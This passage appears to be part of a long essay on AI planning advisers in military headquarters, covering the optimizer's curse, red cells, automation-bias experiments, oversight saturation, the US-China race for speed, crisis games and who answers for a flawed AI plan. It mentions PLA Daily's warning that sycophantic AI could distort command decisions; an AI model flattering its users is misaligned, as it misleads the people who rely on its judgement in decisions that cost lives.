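Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each score towards what similar options have usually been worth. In the example, only a fifth of a score's distance from the average is real, because t² / (t² + s²) = 0.2, so a score of 0.86 becomes 0.57. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, reports that another team independently reached a similar solution at about the same time.

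If the error has the same standard deviation for every option, discounting makes the commander's expectations more realistic but leaves the ranking unchanged. It can change the ranking when the simulation is more accurate for some options than others. Suppose an unusual northern plan scores 0.80 with a standard deviation of error of 0.10, and a familiar southern plan scores 0.70 with one of 0.05. After discounting, the northern plan's score falls to 0.56 and the southern plan's to 0.60, so the southern plan is the better choice despite its lower original score.

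Ben-Haim points out that the starting assumptions are hard to justify. An oil company can look up how its earlier estimates turned out, but no headquarters has records of a hundred similar campaigns. He proposes asking how wrong an estimate could be before the option fell below what the decision-maker needs. If the commander needs at least a 50% chance, the northern plan's score can be wrong by three times its typical error and the southern plan's by four, which again favours the southern plan. If he needs 65%, the northern plan has more room for error. This method doesn't require records of past campaigns, but the staff still has to estimate the size of the errors.

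### A red cell that has not seen the game

The best check on a fitted plan is an opponent who played no part in fitting it. Developers of AI models keep some test questions out of training for the same reason. A headquarters could keep a human red cell away from the simulation, give it the enemy's forces and aims, and let it attack the finished plan. The headquarters should also record every Red move that the umpires refuse, and why.

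Two features of Millennium Challenge are worth copying. Van Riper's computers did not show him Blue's true positions. He also hid his plans from the ambassador who played Red's supreme leader, suspected that the ambassador was deceiving him too, and later learned that his suspicion was correct. A single model playing an entire enemy government might miss this kind of distrust, which can determine whether a reserve moves.

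A red cell is no longer an independent test once the staff revises its plan to beat it, because the staff has begun to fit the plan to those particular officers. The next test needs different officers. Trained red teamers are too scarce to use a new group for every revision, so they are best saved for plans that are nearly finished. One victory over them is also weak evidence, since a plan with a 57% success rate will win a single game more often than not, and the staff will learn more from the moves that surprised it than from the result.

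### Planners' unwritten models

Defenders of AI planning can reply that human staffs also fit their plans to an imagined enemy. An officer who says "he'll never leave the south open" is forecasting what the enemy will do, and nobody can inspect the reasoning behind the forecast. Human analysts in the West made large errors of this kind in the early 1980s. According to The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?*, Australia's intelligence assessors followed their American colleagues in believing that the Soviet leadership was confident of its superiority. The Soviet leaders apparently believed the opposite and feared an American first strike.

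The reply is right that leaving AI out does not remove the problem. A written model even has an advantage, because a sceptic can find its premise and challenge it. RYaN's premise fits into one sentence, which could have appeared at the top of every report.

But a machine can fit a plan much more closely to a mistaken picture of the enemy than people usually can. Three officers comparing three options have little chance of finding one that exploits the errors in that picture, while a program that tries thousands will find many. The program also gives its top option a score, which people may trust more than a colleague's hunch.

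So a staff has reason to write down its own forecasts as well as the machine's. Before anyone runs the simulation, each planner could record the chance that the reserve goes south. If their estimates range from 20% to 80%, the planners disagree about the one fact on which the choice of route depends, and they should find this out before a program gives them a single figure.

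## Do human reviewers catch bad advice?

Suppliers, advocates of partnership and advocates of tools all promise that a human commander will decide. This protects soldiers only if the commander or someone on the staff notices the machine's bad advice. Researchers have mostly studied this with simpler tasks than planning, such as telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones or approving a strike. They have found that people sometimes follow a machine when it is wrong and sometimes ignore it when it is right.

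People have died both when crews relied too much on an automated system and when they rejected correct information from one. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence batteries killed three people, partly because a decision aid made an error and crews left the system on its automated settings by habit. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, discuss the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

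### Approving, checking and judging

Human review of a plan can mean approving it, checking it or judging the question independently. Suppose an AI adviser recommends that the corps attack the rail junction by the northern route. The chief of staff approves the plan by reading and accepting it. A staff officer checks it by comparing it with outside facts, such as the number of pontoons in store. A planner judges independently by choosing a route before he sees the recommendation and then comparing the two.

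Automation bias does the most damage when a reviewer has to approve a recommendation. A busy officer takes the recommendation as a reason to stop looking, and refusing it is more work than accepting it because he has to explain why and find another plan. The bias also weakens checking, because he may assume the software has already compared the bridging plan with the stores list. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 1999 experiments with simulated flying tasks in which people cross-checked less when automation was present and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves.

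Anchoring mainly affects independent judgement. An officer who has already read the northern plan thinks about what he would change in it, perhaps by adding a bridge or lengthening the feint, instead of planning from scratch. He ends up close to the machine's plan, though he may sincerely believe he has judged for himself. Anchoring also narrows what people check. An officer with the northern plan in front of him counts pontoons and never looks up the fuel needed in the south.

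### "The machine said it was okay"

Both biases appeared in the wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. The game was set in the Pacific and was part of a course for officers on theatre army staffs. Wilcox and Metcalf report that one team had access to Donovan, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Earlier trials had led the organisers to discourage the team from using it at first, but the team asked Donovan for solutions as soon as it had permission.

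Donovan's first recommendation did not account for the team's limited resources. The plan looked valid, and the team built its thinking around it. Thirty minutes into play, the players realised that they lacked the resources to carry it out. One of them responded, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team's deference to the machine delayed necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

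The half-hour delay looks like anchoring, and the remark looks like automation bias, since by then the player knew what was wrong with the plan. Wilcox and Metcalf interpreted the remark as deference. But the player could also have been explaining how the team had got into trouble, without wanting to keep the plan.

The game shows that trained officers can fail to check a machine's plan against their resources, even when the organisers have steered them away from relying on it. But one game can't establish how often this happens, or whether AI made it more likely, since unaided staffs overlook shortages too. The players did find the flaw, and half an hour would hardly matter in a contingency plan that takes months to write.

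The results with Donovan are also a poor guide to how well people would catch later systems' errors. Wilcox and Pfaff list weak calculation among Donovan's main faults, and staying within resource limits is largely a matter of calculation. A newer model may get the resources right but make a subtler error that the players might take longer to find.

Researchers would have to play the game many times with and without AI to measure the effect. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) explains that experimental wargames use simplified rules so that researchers can change one thing at a time and run dozens or hundreds of games. If AI raised the share of staffs that overlook a resource limit from 20% to 40%, researchers would need about 80 games with AI and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference.

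### Following wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment on a much simpler task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, an estimated 20% changed their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% of those with somewhat more background and 16% of those with the most. If officers follow the same pattern, a half-day introduction to AI could make them more willing to defer to it.

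However, changing an answer is not always automation bias. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft right, which is barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing is no less likely to be right if they take advice.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers estimate that in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by looking, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. The cadets were better at the task, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

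Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference. Timing may have contributed too, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common and their mistakes well known. The cadets were also in their early twenties and had never served on a corps staff.

The experiment also tested only whether participants would follow a wrong answer, and could not show whether they would overlook something the AI failed to mention. Planners are at least as exposed to that second error. For example, when Donovan left Taiwan out of its advice in the exercise of 1 July 2025, the omission gave the students no wrong statement to catch.

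### Ignoring right advice

Experiments on decisions to use force have found little automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two in which a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real system that recommends targets (abstract reprinted in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, who ran the experiments with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

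A reviewer can be reluctant to approve an AI's recommendations without being good at spotting errors in them. Whether the participants' distrust was sensible depends on whether the AI's recommendations were worse or better than the officers'. The participants were also deciding whether to kill people, which should make anyone hesitate. A planner may not hesitate to accept a machine's estimate of how fast a convoy will move, though an error in it could eventually kill more people.

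In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. Each cadet controlled a simulated gun and decided whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels had a detectable effect on the decisions, apparently because the cadets relied on what they could see. A staff officer can't see next week's battle, so a similar label on a plan ("enemy reserve moves south") might influence him more.

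The West Point experiment's rejection rates are a misleading measure of distrust. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, but they counted advice as followed only if a participant changed an answer to match it. They analysed 516 rounds for the cadets, about as many as all the easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524), so the rejections seem to include cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

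The Marine planning exercises that Chapa and Cantu describe provide better evidence of underuse, as do Berger and colleagues' civilian data on people who had already made up their minds. All these findings are consistent with people weighing a machine's advice against whatever other information or ideas they have. The Australian cadets could see the stranger for themselves. The team on 18 July had no plan of its own when it consulted Donovan, so it had nothing to weigh the machine's plan against.

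### What officers say they trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers rated their trust in various AI systems in an imagined war, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.68 when a human and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. It was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

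The survey measured what officers say, and an officer who distrusts AI in general may still accept its plan when tired. The survey also points to a problem with human control as a safeguard. If officers trust a system more because a person supervises it, a supervisor who catches no errors may make everyone else less careful.

Adding a human reviewer can make results worse. Lushenko cites research in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. If software calculates march times more accurately than the staff does, an officer who overrules it on instinct will add more errors than he removes. For tasks like that, a second calculation by a separate program may be a better check than the officer's opinion.

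### When the machine is usually right

More accurate AI may make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors from relying too much on automated aids when the aids were consistently accurate than when their accuracy varied. A planner who has found no mistakes in 50 plans has little reason to expect one in the next.

Plans may still improve even as reviewers catch a smaller share of the bad ones. Suppose an early system produces 20 seriously flawed plans in every 100, and wary reviewers catch half of them, so ten get through. A later system produces only five, and its more trusting reviewers catch one, so four get through. The headquarters adopts fewer flawed plans, but it now depends almost entirely on the machine to avoid them. If a new version performed worse, or an enemy learned to predict the machine's plans,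 reviewers would catch few of the additional flawed plans.

### 6,000 options and 100 hours

In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, software from each of two companies produced more than 6,000 options in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each option would need at least 100 hours to review one company's output. In two hours, he could review only 120 options, or about 2%, and the software's ranking would determine which ones he saw.

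In one minute, the officer can notice that a plan relies on infrared weapons in cloudy weather, but he would need far longer to judge whether a feint will draw the enemy's reserve away from a river crossing. At 20 minutes per option, which is still quick for a corps plan, he would review six in his two hours.

Many of the 6,000 plans will be near copies, so software could sort them into groups and show him one from each. That is a sensible use of his time, but the way the software groups the plans determines which differences he sees. If it groups them by route, an unusual plan to win over the garrison at the junction might be placed with the northern attacks and not shown to him.

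*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that a person who must approve every decision ends up rubber-stamping them when there are too many to review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a similar problem "oversight saturation" and notes that it can develop unnoticed long before anything fails. The most notorious alleged example comes from targeting in Gaza, where Israeli officers reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds on each AI-generated target. Rautenbach notes that these reports rest on six unnamed officers and remain largely unverified, and Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of these hasty approvals were probably wrong.

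A headquarters can check whether good options have been ranked too low by reading a random sample of the rejected ones. If one rejected option in 50 were worth considering, a sample of 60 would include at least one of these 70% of the time, and reading it would take an hour at a minute per option. If the officers found a good plan far down the list, they would have reason to distrust the whole ranking. This works only if they can recognise a promising plan in a minute, so the sample would have to be smaller for complicated options.

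### Explanations that persuade

An AI adviser can attach a written explanation to every option, but explanations may not help reviewers catch its errors. In an experiment described in *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used an AI model's advice to predict strangers' incomes and whether offenders would commit new crimes. Some also received analyses written by a language model, either all together or one after another. The analyses did not significantly change how accurate people were, how often they followed wrong advice or how often they ignored right advice.

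In the Israeli experiments, when participants received more detailed information, they became as willing to approve strikes recommended by the AI as those recommended by human officers. The researchers conclude that such information leads to more thoughtful evaluation, but the higher approval rate could equally mean that the details were persuasive.

Suppose officers who see no explanations approve 60% of good plans and 40% of bad ones. If explanations raise these figures to 80% and 60%, officers are approving more plans but are no better at telling good from bad. If the figures change to 70% and 20%, the explanations have helped. A language model can argue fluently for a bad plan as well as a good one, so researchers must include bad plans in the test and have the model explain those too.

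Evidence that a reviewer can look up is more useful than a rationale. A reviewer can check "The crossing needs 40 pontoons, and the depot had 52 on Monday" against records, but has nothing to look up for "The northern route preserves tempo." Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested a German tool that always showed the sources for its answers. They gave 30 people half an hour to assess a poison gas attack in Syria using 50 news articles, many of them irrelevant or contradictory. Those with the AI functions produced better assessments, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts. The experiment had few participants and planted no errors in the tool's answers, so it is better evidence that AI helps people search than that human reviewers catch bad advice.

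### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Of the proposed safeguards, **having staff write down their own estimate before seeing the AI's advice** has the best support, though it is indirect. In the West Point experiment, everyone identified the aircraft before seeing any advice, and the cadets rarely made errors by following the AI. But the experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so we don't know how much the order contributed.

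The 18 July game showed that a team discouraged from using a machine may still not form its own plan. If the players had written down a course of action and the resources it needed, they could have compared their plan with Donovan's version.

The instructors who refereed another Army War College game came closer to this. War Room describes the game, in which students fought over Taiwan for three days. When large forces met, the instructors decided the outcome and then had a language model work out the losses. Its report sometimes included made-up facts, which the instructors corrected before the students saw it. They knew the scenario and had already decided the outcome, so many errors would have stood out, but nobody counted the ones they missed.

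A staff may also anchor on its own estimate, even when that estimate is wrong. For a campaign plan, this seems a better risk than anchoring on the machine's estimate, because the staff at least understands its own plan. For a fuel calculation, software is probably more accurate, so it makes more sense to start with the machine's figure and check how it was calculated.

None of the military experiments tested a dissenting human reviewer. The nearest evidence comes from Berger and colleagues' civilian data, in which a second judge helped but still let many of the AI's errors through. An officer whose job is to argue against the plan may do better than a neutral judge, if he did not help write it. He will also need some protection, because a colonel who has already briefed the plan to the general may not welcome a captain's objections.

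**A second model** is cheaper than a human reviewer and isn't subject to fatigue, but if it resembles the first model, it may miss the same problems. Using it to generate questions is safer than using it to give a verdict. In an account published by the Modern War Institute, a brigade's executive officer used an AI tool to generate pointed questions about the staff's plan, including what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. The officer took the questions to a planning meeting, where people answered them. The account credits this with making the planning more rigorous, but the brigade did not compare the meeting with one that had no such questions.

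Stated uncertainty influences trained people. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The description made little difference to the matched members of the public. The advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the cadets gained nothing by heeding them, although Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. A headquarters that labels an option "90% confident" will influence its officers in the same way, so it should first find out whether such options work about 90% of the time.

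NATO intelligence analysts already rate how likely an event is separately from their confidence in that judgment, which depends on the quality of their information. An AI adviser could do the same. If it gives a 70% chance that the reserve goes south, a reviewer needs to know whether that estimate comes from yesterday's drone pictures or a ten-year-old manual, which the percentage alone doesn't show.

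**Planting errors in training** would show how well reviewers catch bad advice. Instructors could slip mistakes into AI plans, such as a bridge that can't carry tanks, and count how many the staff finds. If the staff finds 12 out of 20, its catch rate is 60%, though with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many genuine errors the staff missed. If the same officers found six genuine errors, the plans probably contained about ten, so about four remain. This assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful for an error like leaving out Taiwan.

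None of these experiments shows that such training makes officers better reviewers, and officers who expect planted errors will look harder in class than they will later. But planted errors are the only safeguard here that can be used to test the others. A headquarters could run the same exercise with and without an appointed dissenter, or with and without a written estimate, and keep whichever version finds more errors. The results would also help the headquarters judge whether a staff that has never rejected an AI plan is getting very good plans or reviewing them inattentively, which it can't tell from the staff's record alone.

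**Reserving time to refuse the machine's plan** is also untested. A commander can refuse that plan only if he has another one and enough time to issue new orders. If the staff has no plan of its own, he will probably approve a doubtful plan rather than go without one. A headquarters could keep a simple human plan ready and set the latest hour at which the corps could still switch to it. The players on 18 July took thirty minutes to notice that their plan exceeded their resources. If a staff has two hours and adopts the machine's plan in the last thirty minutes, it may not discover the same problem until the divisions have begun to move.

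## Do speed and rivalry require AI planners?

A common reason for cutting careful review short is that rivals will not wait. The US Department of War (2026) makes this argument in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, in which Secretary Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race and concludes that "speed wins". He orders work on AI agents for everything from campaign planning to strikes, and wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He writes that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend.

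The argument for AI planners is that the force that plans faster wins and rivals are adopting them, so a force without them will lose. The first two claims need separate evidence. Even if both are true, the conclusion may not follow, because two sides that plan with AI might end up in a war that neither wanted.

### When planning is the bottleneck

The belief in speed comes largely from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Whoever completes the loop faster keeps changing the situation before the opponent has understood it. In a tactical engagement, deciding can take up much of the loop's time. A crew that needs 15 minutes to pick a weapon may lose a moving target, so the speeds recorded in the Air Force's DASH experiments would be an advantage.

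A campaign plan takes weeks, but so do other preparations, so faster planning doesn't always make an operation start sooner. Suppose a corps needs ten days to plan an attack on a rail junction and 21 days to bring up fuel and bridging equipment. If the convoys can leave on the first day, the corps is ready on day 21 whether planning takes ten days or two. If the convoys have to wait until the staff has chosen a route, the corps needs 31 days, and an AI adviser that cuts planning to two days saves about a quarter of that time. Staffs already try to avoid this wait by sending out warning orders, which let units start moving before the plan is complete. Once the corps is ready, the government may take another week to approve the attack, or refuse. The experiments that timed AI planners measured only the time taken to produce a plan, so they can't show how often planning delays an operation.

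The 2026 war with Iran shows how much longer a war can last than each cycle of finding and striking a target. American forces, using AI to sort potential targets, struck more than 10,000 of them in the first four weeks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The fighting then became a hunt for hidden Iranian missiles and drones, which one military analysis called a "90-second war" taking place over several months. The war might have lasted even longer without AI.

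Planning speed matters more once an operation is under way. If the enemy destroys the corps's bridges on the second day, two divisions are stuck on the river bank within range of its guns until the staff has a new plan. The supplies are already there and the government has already agreed, so the divisions are waiting only for the plan. This is the strongest argument for a fast AI planner, although its plans are hard to check in a hurry.

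Some Chinese military academics take a broader view of speed. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) describes commentary in which advantage depends on the speed, resilience and cost of the whole system, from sensors to logistics. Two of these academics recommend disrupting the enemy's networks rather than matching its weapons one for one. If they are right, a fast AI planner does little for a force with slow supply columns, and it may give the enemy another network to attack.

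### What China is known to have

OODA Loop's *How China could use DeepSeek for an era of war* notes that the amount of AI the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has in service is a state secret. Outsiders therefore have to rely on research papers, patents, tenders and the state press, which are evidence of different things.

The boldest speed figures come from research papers. In May 2025 a team at Xi'an Technological University announced that its system, built on the Chinese language model DeepSeek, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and said human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, said it could not verify this. The comparison is also odd, because 48 hours for 10,000 scenarios allows about 17 seconds for each, which is too short for any staff to plan anything. DefenseMirror's *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate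 Military Scenarios* (2025) describes the system as generating the scenarios, which are situations to plan for rather than plans.

Another Chinese system reportedly made decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders in simulated amphibious assaults. The Defense Post's headline, *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, is misleading, however, because the 90% measures how accurately the system identified relevant information, not how good its decisions were.

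For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for decision support, but the paper mentions only one meant to help operational-level commanders with planning. Most of the requests they studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. The collection leaves out classified purchases, which might well include a system for planning a real war.

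State media do describe working systems, mostly in classrooms and on training grounds. *传承抗大精神，锻造智能化尖兵* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) reports that students at the PLA's Joint Operations College used an AI decision-support system to respond to a surprise attack in a command exercise. American staff colleges are trying much the same thing. *用好AI为战斗力赋能* (Zhang, Li and Mao, 2026) describes a missile brigade training against an AI-driven enemy, but the brigade's task was to stop a single drone. The nearest thing to a fielded planner may be a product of the arms maker Norinco, though it planned strikes, which are a much smaller problem than a campaign. *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that it devised these plans from drone data during a PLA exercise.

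Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND (2026) reviewed more than 100 Chinese articles and news reports from January 2024 to July 2025 for *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. They found plenty of accounts of AI in logistics and training, but only concepts for using AI to speed up the decision loop, with no concrete applications or published results.

There is good evidence that China wants AI planners, but no public evidence that a PLA headquarters plans real campaigns with one. This could change quickly. An analyst quoted in C4ISRNET's *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) sees no reason why the PLA would not copy what the United States and Israel did in Iran. Chinese writers have described the goal for some time. According to NDU Press (2025), some expect language models to help commanders study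 similar past wars at first, and later to write entire operational plans.

Such a planner might not improve the PLA's plans. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, notes that President Xi Jinping has removed five of the six men he appointed to the top military commission in 2022, and that the post of chief of the joint staff, who is responsible for operational planning, is vacant. Lim suspects that Xi hopes AI will make up for the missing competence. But planning software depends on reports about readiness and supplies, and officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate. Target-recognition software is less affected because it uses sensor data. If Lim is right, the PLA's AI may improve its targeting well before it improves its campaign plans.

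### Each side's reason is the other

Chinese and American arguments for haste are very similar. A commentary by Zhang, printed with the report on the missile brigade, asserts that whoever masters a new technology first holds the initiative, a claim that would fit in Hegseth's memorandum. *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* (Liu, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the official newspaper PLA Daily cited the American and Israeli use of AI against Iran as a reason for the PLA to move faster, including on software that generates and compares combat plans. Probasco and colleagues treat China's quick prototyping as a reason for Washington to prototype faster.

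Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, calls this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe. He rejects the term "arms race" because military spending on AI was far too small, at roughly 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. That figure is from 2020 and is a poor guide to spending in 2026, but the dilemma doesn't depend on it. If both sides plan twice as fast, they have less time to react and neither gains on the other.

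Many Chinese experts share the worry. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future war, most by authors connected with the PLA or the defence industry. Almost every article that dealt with escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control. That view departs from established Chinese military theory, which holds that Beijing can control a conventional crisis and even benefit from it. Some authors also feared that competition would lead countries to deploy systems before testing them properly. The articles are not official guidance, and Bresnick saw no sign that policy was about to change.

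Wang and colleagues found little about escalation in the later material they read. They can't tell whether PLA researchers lack interest in escalation or discuss it only in classified journals. Most of their sources were engineering journals, so concerns about it may appear elsewhere. PLA Daily warned in June 2026 that AI which flatters its users could distort command decisions and wargames and make miscalculation more likely, as Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. Xi has also urged less haste than Hegseth. In July 2026 he told the PLA to build an intelligent military system "gradually" and to test rigorously under combat conditions, according to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). Speeches are a poor guide to practice, but this evidence is too weak to justify skipping American tests based on the claim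 that China is skipping its own.

### The CSIS crisis games

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the best-known experiment on whether a rival's AI makes crises more dangerous. In early 2023, CSIS ran two crisis games with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led Green State, a nuclear power that had promised to defend a small ally against another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS had scripted Purple's moves so that the crisis would get worse whatever the players did.

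The organisers assigned players at random to two groups and gave both the same briefing, apart from one intelligence estimate. One group learned how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. In the first round, each player picked three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second round, Purple bombed the ally's bases, and in the third it struck Green's airfields, ports and early-warning radars.

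CSIS found no significant difference between the groups in their strategy or in how they rated the risk of nuclear war. It concluded that varying levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy, but the experiment can't support a claim that broad. Both groups faced a rival with AI and differed in what they knew about it, so the games didn't test the effect of facing a rival with AI rather than one without it. With about 15 players in each group, the games could also reliably detect only a very large effect, such as 30% of one group and 80% of the other choosing the same option.

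The only significant difference came in the third round, when the players who didn't know how Purple used its AI chose more aggressive conventional attacks, while the others kept to limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. Uncertainty may have caused this difference. But CSIS reported six comparisons, and if they were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. The players also discussed the crisis in their groups, so one persuasive person could have swayed several choices.

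These games are weak evidence about headquarters that plan with AI. The players imagined a rival's AI when ChatGPT had been public for only a few months. None of them had an AI adviser offering or ranking options, and they generally assumed that human leaders made the decisions on both sides. The games are more useful as a warning about secrecy, since Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, also expects the risk of escalation to rise if outsiders can't tell how an AI-assisted PLA reaches its decisions. CSIS wanted later games to include a rival without AI. They should also give half the teams a working AI adviser and put some of them under a tight deadline.

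### Time to change one's mind

The argument against speed is that delay gives leaders a chance to stop. In October 1962, when American spy planes found Soviet missiles in Cuba, many of President Kennedy's advisers first favoured air strikes. Almost a week later, he announced a naval blockade instead. AI Frontiers notes that many of the most dangerous options came up in the first frantic days and that the Americans later dropped them. An AI adviser could perhaps have given Kennedy a full invasion plan on the first evening. He would not have had to use it, but governments sometimes keep talking because their armies aren't ready, and an early plan could weaken that reason to wait.

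Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, accepts that a faster war pushes leaders towards snap judgements, but argues that faster analysis can give them more time to think. If a government has ten days to decide and its staff needs eight to prepare the options, the leaders have two days to consider them. If AI cuts the staff's work to three days, the leaders have seven.

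The same five days would also let the government attack earlier, and its rival can't tell which it intends. The rival may then shorten its own deliberations to be safe. Scharre compares this with stock markets, where automated trading has helped cause sudden crashes. Market regulators can halt trading when prices move too fast, but states in a crisis have no regulator and would have to agree on their own pauses.

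A mistaken belief in the advantage of speed can itself be dangerous. Before the First World War, many leaders thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured whoever attacked first, though the new weapons in fact favoured the defender. AI Frontiers argues that this belief helped to hurry them into war in 1914. Nobody yet knows whether AI planning favours the attacker or the defender, so a government that acts as though it must strike first would be taking the same gamble.

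### Fast tests or early use

Rivalry is a good reason to test AI planners quickly, but it doesn't make an untested one safer. Scharre recommends rapid experiments and prototypes, followed by rigorous tests under realistic conditions before deployment. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. In April 2000, that problem caused a crash that killed 19 servicemen.

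A command that kept a standard set of exercises with planted errors could probably test each new model on them within Hegseth's 30 days. It would then know at least whether the new version was worse than the old one.

Supporters of early use reply that a force learns only by using a system. Stanley (2026), testifying for the Pentagon to the House Armed Services Committee, argued that the Iran operation had settled whether AI-enabled warfare works and that the question now was how to extend it to three million users. Horowitz adds that people learn through experience how far to trust a technology, and that waiting can also do harm. In the American Civil War, Union generals distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already good enough, and the delay probably hurt their army.

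But an AI planner is harder to test than a rifle, which can be tried on a firing range in an afternoon. Horowitz also expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people overestimate a new technology. The Iran operation combined many uses of AI against a weaker enemy, so its success doesn't show that AI wrote better campaign plans than officers would have.

Using AI also teaches a force less about planning than about targeting. A targeting crew can often find out the same day whether it hit the right building, but a command could write contingency plans with AI for ten years and, unless a war came, never learn whether they were any good. It would learn more from a week's exercise against a human red cell that is free to win. No exercise can fully reproduce a real enemy's attempts to deceive the software, so a force that has only practised will encounter them late. It can gain some of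 that experience by using the adviser in live operations but limiting it to march tables and fuel calculations.

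## Who answers for the plan, and what the rules require

Any force that adopts AI planners will eventually carry out a bad plan that one of them proposed. Somebody then has to explain the deaths, compensate the families and correct the fault. Much of the law on this is older than AI, and governments are still writing the rest.

### One wrong entry

Suppose the town beside the northern crossing emptied when the fighting began, and the corps's database lists it as evacuated. Eleven weeks later, about 3,000 people have gone home. An aid organisation emailed the headquarters' civil affairs office to say so, but nobody updated the database.

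An AI adviser retrieves the entry and leaves out its date. It proposes the northern route, partly because the corps can shell the town's outskirts freely and drive through empty streets. The simulated enemy sends its reserve south. An AI umpire, using the same database, moves the corps through the town without delay, and the northern route wins 80% of the games. A staff officer at the end of an 18-hour shift copies that figure onto a slide with the words "civilian presence: none". The commander approves the plan. The shelling kills dozens of townspeople, fleeing cars block the streets, and the leading battalion loses 40 soldiers while it waits under fire.

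The wargame could not have exposed the error because it relied on the same entry, but it made everyone more confident.

The staff officer could most easily have caught the mistake, by looking up the entry's date or telephoning civil affairs. He can plead that he was exhausted and had a hundred other entries to check, which shifts some of the blame to whoever set his hours. Under American military law, a court-martial could convict him of dereliction of duty for negligence alone, though a reprimand is more likely.

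The commander saw one slide and could not have known about the email. But he could have asked how old the information was and who had confirmed it. Weeks earlier, he could have ordered that no plan treat a town as empty unless someone had checked within the past two days. Failing to give that order is a more serious fault than failing to guess that one entry was wrong.

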